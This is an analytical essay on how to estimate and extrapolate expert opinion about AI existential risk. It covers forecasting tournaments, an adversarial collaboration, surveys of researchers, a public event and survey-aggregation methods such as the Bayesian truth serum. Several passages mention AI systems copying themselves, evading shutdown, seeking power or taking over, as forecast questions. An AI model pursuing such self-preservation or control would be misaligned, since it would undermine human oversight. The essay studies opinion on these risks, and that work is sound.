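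*Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes research on AI, takes a similar view of AGI forecasts. It describes the available sources as "different groups of experts with different weaknesses" and calls none of their forecasts especially reliable. Karger warned against splitting the difference, since both groups could be too high or both too low. He suggested testing a decision with each group's number to see whether the answer changes. If a safety measure is worthwhile at both 0.38% and 3%, people can decide without settling which group to trust. If it is worthwhile only at 3%, the decision depends on which group they trust, and confidence in either answer is hard to justify.

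The woman's estimate of 30% is higher than everyone's here. If by catastrophe she means the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, her estimate is two and a half times the AI experts' median and 14 times the superforecasters'. She could fairly say that both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters would still want to know why faster progress should make her so much more worried than it made them. If most of her 30% is for a future in which people survive but don't have control, the tournament didn't ask about it, and her position is roughly what it was after the surveys.

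## What happens when people are given arguments, time and opponents

The extrapolation method assumes that people's views would shift if they learned more, and that an outsider can tell in which direction. Researchers can check this by asking people's views before and after giving them arguments, though the result depends on which arguments people hear, from whom and for how long. They can also compare people who already know the arguments with people who don't. This takes less effort, but the two groups may differ in many other ways.

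In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, four months of debate changed hardly anyone's mind, which is evidence against a large shift. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the case for worrying, and that a few months of discussing it among a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb it. Other readers suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to test whether more time and better opponents would make a difference.

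### Eight weeks with the other side

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the institute published in March 2024, describes how Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose the 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The organisers started from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

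The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's series of essays on why this century may be decisive, along with other material on AI risk. The two groups then argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange turned hostile. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarize each other's views, then look for questions that might settle their disagreement. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

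Forecasters estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but machines make all the decisions wouldn't count.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
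|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end. The sceptics didn't move in a clear direction. Five raised their forecasts because of something they had learned or reconsidered, four lowered them, and the group's median rose while its mean fell.

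Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released shortly before the project began. They would probably have made the same change just from reading the news. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and the sixth gave no reason.

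Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics doubted anyone could kill every human, thought extinction would need many separate things to go wrong, and distrusted arguments without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought that making AI systems pursue human goals was an unsolved technical problem, and expected competition to make companies careless. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some on both sides complained that the others had misunderstood them.

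This is the most thorough test of what careful sceptics think after seeing the case for worry, but it is weaker evidence about people who haven't seen it yet. The organisers recruited sceptics who had just finished a four-month tournament on the same subject and still put the risk below 1%, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. The trusted people Muehlhauser had in mind, most of whom had probably never considered the question, might change their views much more.

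Small changes in belief are also common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports the experiences of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said there was no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars seldom gave up their original theories, but many came away with a better idea of when each theory held.

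### Which news would change their minds

The organisers also wanted to know what would change the participants' minds in future. They called a question a crux if learning its answer would alter someone's forecast. The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Thirty-three became questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four became questions they worked on for about an hour. All but one of these would have an answer by 2030.

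For each crux, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers could then work out what each person ought to believe if the event didn't happen, because the two possibilities have to average out to the current forecast:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event).

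In an example from the report, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will learn to copy themselves and avoid being shut down, and would put the risk at 28% if they did. If they don't, her estimate should fall to (20 − 0.35 × 28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

The same equation limits how much people can expect their estimates to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will one day put it at 1% or higher, because that possibility alone would put her estimate above 0.1%. More generally, if she expects new evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now. An outsider can still predict that she will become more worried, but only by knowing something she doesn't or by noticing that she has reasoned badly. Beckstead's method is therefore demanding, because the analyst has to claim one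 of those advantages over people she has chosen for their good judgement.

The question that would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants to whom they gave the names Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart. If the testers found these abilities, Blake would barely move and Yael would rise to 30.5%, which would widen the gap to about 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining the two participants' views, the organisers gave the discovery a 22% chance,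 so the expected gap is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

The best crux in the project would thus reduce a disagreement of nearly 23 points by only about one point, mostly because nothing happened and Yael became a little less worried. For many other pairs the answer would make no difference, and for a few it would increase the disagreement.

Several topics that are common in public debate had almost no effect on forecasts. The median person in both groups wouldn't change their forecast on learning that the US economy had grown by an average of 4% a year until 2030, that the government had made testing of AI systems compulsory, or that AI had written successful apps and academic review articles on its own. The wording of the questions may explain some of these results. Participants thought it mattered a great deal whether AI systems tend to seek power, but a question about whether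 four peer-reviewed papers would show this had no effect, partly because some people thought such papers would be easy to produce.

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate from 0.1% to 1%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates. That would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 6% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues think conformity probably explains this less than information does, since people whose reasoning you trust have presumably seen something important if they change their minds.

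This complicates extrapolation. If ten trusted people all wait to see what the others conclude, they may all stay where they are, although each would move if a few of the others did, or they may all move after one of them does. An analyst who estimates each person's shift separately and averages them will miss both possibilities. With eleven people in each group and mostly ten-minute forecasts, the exact ranking of the questions means little, but the questions about peers were among the few that stayed near the top after the organisers allowed for chance.

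### Disagreements that more argument didn't reach

The two groups agreed about much of the future. Both thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They differed over what would follow and how soon. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

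The two groups' estimates of the danger were also much closer over a longer period. The organisers asked for the chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, by causing extinction, halving the human population, or making people's lives so bad that they rated their well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Someone who gives a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe, without defining the catastrophe or giving a date, could therefore agree with the median sceptic. Both groups stressed that they had little confidence in such distant forecasts, and an estimate of 30% over a thousand years may mean only that almost anything could happen.

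Loosening the definition of catastrophe without moving the deadline narrowed the gap much less. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group gave a median of 32% and the sceptics 1%. The sceptics' doubts about whether an AI could hunt down the last survivors therefore explain only part of the gap.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the rest comes from differences in outlook that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to rely on a theoretical argument with several steps. The sceptics thought such arguments had a poor record in forecasting and wanted to see an AI system do something dangerous first. On this account, demonstrations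 would shift the sceptics' views, but further reading would hardly affect them. An analyst who asks what they would think "if they knew more" therefore has to decide whether she means more arguments or more events, although she can only give them arguments.

The sceptics still took their low probabilities seriously. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25% chance. These sceptics might agree with the concerned group about what to do even though their probabilities differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

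### Do researchers who know the arguments worry more?

Few AI researchers will give up 80 hours to consider the risks of their work, so other studies have relied on shorter encounters. In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 of them, presented the standard arguments for existential risk from AI and asked for their reactions. Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred material written by other machine-learning researchers, with more technical content and less philosophy. If the same argument is more persuasive coming from a colleague than from a philosopher, then what researchers would think if they knew the arguments depends on who presents them.

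The interviews were better suited to collecting objections than to measuring changes of mind. A survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to do both. Field used transcripts of 42 of the interviews to write nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and around a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field knew through the fellowship that supported his research.

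The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that these systems can be switched off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

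The clusters are groups of beliefs, however, and many respondents held some beliefs from each. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to work on it, so the fact that most experts are concerned is weak evidence of how large they think the risk is.

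Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. These are the shares who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it, and the shares who knew it fairly well or well:

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar | Knew it at least fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise systems more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
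| Instrumental convergence | Tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed with one of its main predictions, that a drive for self-preservation will emerge in advanced systems. Specialists can also be unfamiliar with basic terms in their own field. More than 40% of these respondents were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a basic concept in the theory of machine learning.

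People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23. Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern as strong, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

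He suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But as with the gap between specialists and other researchers, people may have been worried before they read the research. People who like abstract argument may also be more likely both to read the research and to believe it. Safety researchers alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose that a survey includes 90 ordinary researchers, 20 of whom know a safety term, and that half of those who know it and half of those who don't think the risks are overstated. If the survey also includes ten safety researchers, who all know the term and don't think the risks are overstated, then only a third of the 30 people who know the term consider the risks overstated, compared with half of the 70 who don't know it, even though learning the term changed nobody's mind. The safety researchers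 in Field's survey did differ a lot from the others. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

An experiment within the survey avoids this problem. Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on why machines with the wrong objectives are dangerous. Another was an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of rapid progress in the near future. The fourth, a Wired article about preventing misuse of AI, didn't mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison. Because the texts were assigned at random, a difference between the groups afterwards would have come from the texts.

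Field found that people became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant. Even Russell's text, which they rated the most convincing of the four, didn't clearly change how concerned they were. One reader complained that it extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another saw only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. On the statement about overstated risks, the average of 22 answers has a standard error of about a quarter of a point (1.19 / √22) on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after gives a more precise estimate, but probably not precise enough to detect a shift of a tenth of a point. Field interprets the result as a sign that people hold coherent worldviews that resist change. That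 may be right, and it would fit what happened in the adversarial collaboration. But it is hard to square with his suggestion that sceptics mainly lack knowledge, since giving them some had so little effect. Both could be true if five minutes of reading is too little to make anyone familiar with a field, but then the experiment hasn't tested his suggestion about knowledge.

### An hour with one persuasive speaker

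An audience at Harvard changed its views more. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on superhuman AI he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

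The mean estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The shift in the median, from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, makes the change look larger than it was. Most people (61%) chose the same band both times, and of the 35 who changed, 29 went up and six went down.

People's reactions depended on how much they had already heard about the subject. Among the 15 who said they had heard only a little, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. This pattern is consistent with learning, since people who know less have more to learn. But familiarity had made no clear difference to estimates before the event, and afterwards the newcomers tended to be more worried than the experts. If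 the experts' view is the best available guide to what newcomers would think after years of reading, then many newcomers raised their estimates too much in the first hour and would later partly reverse the change.

Nobody knows whether they did, because Kestin and Soares didn't survey the audience again. They also had no control group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Soares had an obvious interest in the result. He is also one of the five safety researchers whose change of mind would most reassure the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration. The event is good evidence that a skilled advocate can raise people's estimates for an evening. In Beckstead's terms, it is closer to trying a single theoretical argument on strangers than to letting trusted people see all the evidence.

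### Deliberative polling

The Harvard study had a self-selected audience and one main speaker. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin began developing in the late 1980s, aims to avoid both problems. The organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite people from it to a weekend event or several online sessions. They send participants a briefing that supporters and opponents have checked for balance. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, question panels of experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the original survey again. In the better studies, a control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions, so the organisers can subtract any change caused by the news.

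In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta used this method with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants discussed questions about generative AI, such as how far a chatbot should behave like a human. These are mostly questions of value, so any change in the answers is weak evidence of how people would revise their estimate of the probability of extinction.

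The hardest step in holding a deliberative poll on AI catastrophe would be writing the briefing. Giving the concerned and sceptical sides ten pages each would present them as equally credible, while dividing the pages by how many researchers hold each view would build existing opinion into the material. Participants also influence each other in small groups, so some changes of opinion might come from listening to a confident person at the table.

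A random sample of the public isn't Muehlhauser's elite either, but the procedure would work just as well with a sample of scientists, business leaders and senior officials. If enough of them agreed to spend a weekend on it, the result would come close to directly measuring the shift from p to q, which Beckstead and Muehlhauser could only guess. It would still measure only the participants' views at the end of the weekend.

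### Predicting opinion at full knowledge

Another method from political science uses survey data to estimate what people would think if they were well informed, without gathering or briefing them. Larry Bartels introduced it in 1996 to estimate how Americans would have voted in presidential elections if they had all been well informed, and Scott Althaus extended it to opinions on policy. People often call the results "enlightened preferences". Researchers start with an ordinary survey that also measures knowledge, for example with a short quiz, and records characteristics such as age, education and occupation. They use regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once, to estimate how opinion varies with knowledge within each demographic group. They then calculate what opinion would be if everyone had the top knowledge score and their other characteristics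 stayed the same.

Suppose that a survey of AI researchers, 60% of them academics and 40% in industry, measures their knowledge of AI risk on a scale from 0 to 1. The regression gives these predictions for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, where k is her knowledge score:

academics: 6% + 10k
industry: 4% + 5k (both in percentage points)

Academics have an average score of 0.4, so their average estimate is 6 + 4 = 10%. People in industry average 0.2, which gives 4 + 1 = 5%. The overall average today is

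0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%.

With full knowledge, k is 1 for everyone. Academics would then say 16% and people in industry 9%, so the enlightened average is

0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 9% = 13.2%.

The method estimates that the average would rise by 5.2 points if everyone knew the arguments. Letting the effect of knowledge vary by group matters because the same facts may lead people with different interests or values to different conclusions.

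Critics object that knowledge may be correlated with traits that the survey didn't measure. The regression treats the difference between knowledgeable and ignorant people as the effect of learning. If people's earlier worries about AI explain half of the slope in each group, teaching everyone would raise the average by only 2.6 points, to 10.6%. If they explain all of it, the average would stay at 8%. The survey data would be identical in every case. Controlling for more traits helps only if they include the right ones, and few surveys ask people how worried they were about AI before they had read anything about it.

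Also, few researchers are near the top of the scale. In Field's survey, only 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition at least fairly well. A prediction of what fully informed researchers would believe would therefore depend heavily on a small group that probably includes many safety specialists. It would come close to assuming that everyone who learned enough would agree with that group.

The analyst must also decide which kind of knowledge makes someone informed. The most worried people in Field's survey knew more about safety concepts than the others but slightly less about practical machine learning. Raising everyone's safety knowledge to the maximum would therefore increase predicted concern, while raising their machine learning knowledge might reduce it. A sceptical engineer and a safety researcher could each write a quiz on the subject they considered essential, run the same regression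 on the same answers, and find that better-informed people would agree with them.

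## How well people and language models guess what others think

Guessing what people think today is easier than guessing what they would think after learning more, because an analyst doesn't have to imagine the effect of new evidence and can check her answer with a survey. Large errors in guessing current opinion are therefore a reason to be cautious about guesses of what people would think if they knew more.

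### Researchers guessing their colleagues' views

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Respondents gave their views on 32 statements about their field and predicted what share of their colleagues would agree with each one. The idea of asking for predictions came from two philosophers who had surveyed their own profession and suspected that the received wisdom in a field may reflect "what most people think most people think".

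The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. They made each prediction by choosing one of five ranges, such as 20–40%, and the team averaged the midpoints. These are some of the figures from the published version:

| Statement, shortened | Average prediction | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
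| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | 57% | 73% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |

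The largest error was about scaling. Researchers thought nearly half their colleagues believed bigger models would be enough, but only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of large models didn't reflect what most of the field thought. Anyone who had estimated researchers' opinions from that discussion would probably have made the same mistake.

The average prediction for the statement on catastrophe was only one point too high. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to guess what researchers think about AI risk, but respondents judged only whether a catastrophe is plausible, not how likely it is. Some also said that all-out nuclear war was too high a bar and that they would have agreed with a milder version.

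The close match may also be partly luck. The average predictions for all 32 statements lay between 35% and 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. When people are unsure, their guesses tend to average out near the middle of the scale, so they look accurate whenever actual agreement is also near the middle.

Individual guesses were much less accurate than the averages. The team grouped respondents by how confident they were in their predictions, and even the most accurate group missed by 18.5 percentage points on average. Someone who chose 40–60% for every statement would have missed by only about 17 points. The 5% who called themselves completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 points, but the only statistically significant difference between groups was the one between them and the most accurate group.

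Averaging the guesses reduced the typical error to about 12 points. The averages also correlated with actual agreement at about 0.77, so the researchers as a group had a fair idea of which statements were more popular. An analyst who wants to know what AI researchers think but has no survey would do better to collect guesses from many of them than to trust her own guesses or one insider's.

Some of the gaps could be due to who answered. Respondents predicted the views of everyone who qualified, but the team could compare those predictions only with the answers of the 5% who took part, mostly academics and disproportionately American. This probably doesn't explain the largest gaps. For example, people in industry were less supportive than academics of drawing on other disciplines, but 68% of them still supported it, well above the predicted 53%.

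### A prediction about safety researchers

In 2017, after talking to a researcher he trusted from outside his own institute, Bensinger made a prediction about the safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He thought at least 80% of them would see more than a 10% chance that the future permanently loses much of its value because researchers fail to solve one or more technical safety problems. His 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk let him check the prediction.

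In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) reports that 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave a probability above 10% on the survey question closest to his original claim. Among those who did technical safety research, 10 of 15 (67%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but conceded that the result cast some doubt on the claim and that he should have hedged more when repeating it.

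How badly he did depends on whom he meant by "safety researchers". If the true share was 80%, the probability that 11 or fewer of 19 people would give more than 10% is about 2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the result for the wider group. The probability for 10 or fewer of 15 technical researchers is about 16%, so chance could plausibly explain that result.

His choice of threshold mattered too. At least two of the 15 technical researchers answered exactly 10%, so they didn't count as saying "more than 10%". If he had predicted that 80% of technical researchers would say "10% or more", he would have been right, because at least 12 of the 15 did. People tend to answer in round numbers, which also affects the AI Impacts medians, and this can make a reasonable guess about other people look worse than it was.

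Bensinger invited others to guess his survey's results before he published them. In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, one reader said they would be surprised by a figure below 10% or above 60% for either of the two main questions. The means were about 30% and 40%, but the reader's range was too wide to show much skill at guessing. Someone commenting on the *Existential risk from AI survey results* had predicted figures well below the real ones, but had correctly expected MIRI staff to be much more worried than the rest. People who follow the field may therefore know which groups are more worried without knowing how worried they are.

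Bensinger also noticed that people who gave high probabilities left more substantive comments, though he didn't know why. Anyone who judged the group's opinion from the comments would have read a disproportionate amount from its most worried members.

### The false consensus effect

Bensinger gave AI catastrophe a high probability and overestimated how many of his colleagues did the same. This may be an example of the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. The psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues named the effect in 1977. In one of their experiments, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Students who agreed thought that about 62% of their fellow students would agree, while those who refused thought that about 33% would.

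The two groups can't both have been right, but neither was necessarily being foolish. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out that a person's own choice is evidence of what others will choose. Suppose a student has no idea what share of students would agree, and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she then counts herself as a random sample of one, her best estimate is

The result is (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) ≈ 67% if she agrees and (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) ≈ 33% if she refuses.

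These are close to the guesses the real students made. The effect becomes a mistake when people have better evidence and still rely heavily on their own opinion. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 30% chance, and knows nothing about other people's estimates, could reasonably guess that they are near hers. Once she knows that the median among 1,489 researchers is 10%, she can learn almost nothing more about their estimates from her own.

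### When elites misread the public

People can also make the opposite mistake, called pluralistic ignorance, in which they wrongly assume that others don't share their views. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) found this among Americans who work on foreign policy in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*. They combined seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign-policy elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites included officials, congressional staff, academics, journalists, think-tank experts and interest-group leaders. The elites estimated how much of the public held a given view on 24 questions, such as whether the United States should send weapons to Ukraine, and the researchers compared these estimates with the public's answers.

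The elites' average estimate was close to the truth on only one of the 24 questions. The correlation between estimated and actual support was 0.06, so their guesses gave almost no indication of which policies were more popular. They consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. On average, 78% of them underestimated support for policies that involve the country in world affairs, and 93% overestimated support for policies that reduce that involvement. In 2018, 99% of them thought international trade was good for the economy, but only 44% realised that most of the public agreed.

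Such errors could come from projection, which means assuming that others think as you do, or from a stereotype of the public. Kertzer and colleagues describe a person's guess as a mixture of the two:

guess = D × own view + (1 − D) × stereotype,

where D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar she thinks the other group is to her. Own view is 100% if she supports the policy and 0% if she opposes it.

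Suppose 70% of the public supports a policy, the stereotype is that 40% do, and D is 0.2. A supporter would guess 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52%, and an opponent would guess 0.8 × 40 = 32%. The 20-point difference comes from projection. But both guesses are too low, and projection alone can't explain that, because it would make the supporter guess too high.

The real answers followed this pattern. Supporters and opponents of outward-looking policies both underestimated how popular those policies were, and both overestimated support for isolationist ones. Kertzer and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of a person's own view from the effect of the type of policy. Supporting a policy raised a person's estimate of public support by about 10 points, while the errors for outward-looking and isolationist policies differed by about 48 points. The second figure combines underestimates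 for one type with overestimates for the other, so the typical error on a single question was smaller.

Working in government didn't make people more accurate, even in Congress, where a good sense of public opinion should be especially valuable. Political elites do much better on domestic issues. In four earlier studies, their estimates correlated with actual opinion at 0.58 to 0.97. So people can sometimes guess others' views well, but an analyst who knows a group only by its popular image may do very badly. That could happen with business leaders or generals, whose views on AI catastrophe few surveys have measured.

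### Guessing how much people will move

An experiment in the same project comes closer to what extrapolation requires. In 2018, 588 elites and 1,000 members of the public read about an imaginary country that had invaded its neighbour. The researchers told a random half of them that NATO supported sending troops to push out the invaders, and told the other half that NATO opposed it. Everyone said whether they would support the mission and estimated how many others would.

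NATO's support raised the share of the public in favour by 19 percentage points. The elites' guesses about the public were only 4 points higher when NATO was in favour, so the elites underestimated the effect by 15 points. The public guessed its own level of support more accurately than the elites did, but also underestimated the effect by 15 points.

Elites made the same mistake about one another. When NATO opposed the mission, they guessed their peers' support to within about two points. When NATO endorsed it, their guesses were about 19 points too low. They knew roughly where their peers stood without the endorsement but underestimated how much it would move them, so in the terms used for extrapolated opinion, they were right about p but wrong about q.

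The experiment is a limited test of extrapolation because each person saw only one version, so nobody had to predict a change directly, and because a sentence about NATO is much simpler than the case for worrying about AI. Four months of argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly changed anyone's mind, so an analyst who predicted small shifts there would have been about right. It may matter that many people in the NATO experiment trusted NATO's judgement. Participants in the adversarial collaboration also expected to change their minds most if people whose reasoning they trusted changed theirs. An analyst could therefore overestimate the effect of arguments and underestimate the effect of endorsements.

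### Using guesses to find better answers

Guesses about what other people think can be useful even when they are wrong. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. His method, called the Bayesian truth serum, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. People score higher when their answer is more common than the group predicted, and when their own predictions are accurate.

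In symbols, let xⱼ be the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ the share a particular person predicted, and ȳⱼ the average of everyone's predictions (the geometric mean). If she gave answer k, her score is

ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ).

The first term of the score rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted, and the second penalizes inaccurate predictions. The incentive to answer honestly comes from the reasoning behind the false consensus effect. If people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, each person should expect her true opinion to be more common than the others predict, and so should expect her honest answer to score best.

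Prelec and two colleagues later turned this idea into a rule for choosing the correct answer, known as the "surprisingly popular" rule. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty say yes and predict that 80% will say yes. Forty say no, but expect most people to get it wrong and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%,

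which leaves 24% for "no". "No" got 40%, so it did better than predicted, and the rule selects it although it lost the vote. The capital is in fact Harrisburg. Under the truth serum, each person who said no would score about 0.51 and each person who said yes about −0.34.

Both methods have had some success. In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, Leslie John and colleagues promised some of them a larger charity donation on their behalf if their truth serum scores indicated honesty. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without the incentive. In 2017 Prelec and his colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

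These results depend on assumptions that may fail for AI risk. The truth serum requires a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and update them rationally. The surprisingly popular rule works best when the people who know the right answer know that others don't. It can fail when a small group holds a false belief and knows it is a minority. Suppose 5% of people believe a false theory and correctly predict that 5% believe it, while everyone else predicts 1%. The average prediction is 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.2%. The theory is about four times as popular as predicted, so it counts as true under the rule.

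AI safety specialists know that most AI researchers are less worried than they are, so they might do well under this rule whether they are right or wrong. The NLP survey gives a rough idea of how the rule would apply to researchers as a whole. On the catastrophe statement, 64% disagreed and the average prediction for disagreement was 63%, a gap too small to favour either side. On scaling, disagreement was 30 points more common than predicted, which under the rule would count strongly against the claim that scaling up existing methods is enough. But the researchers may have guessed wrong because public discussion overrepresented enthusiasts, in which case the gap would be a result of publicity and not evidence about scaling.

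### Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, a simpler method, rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it for its long-run questions. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander explained that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to converge on.

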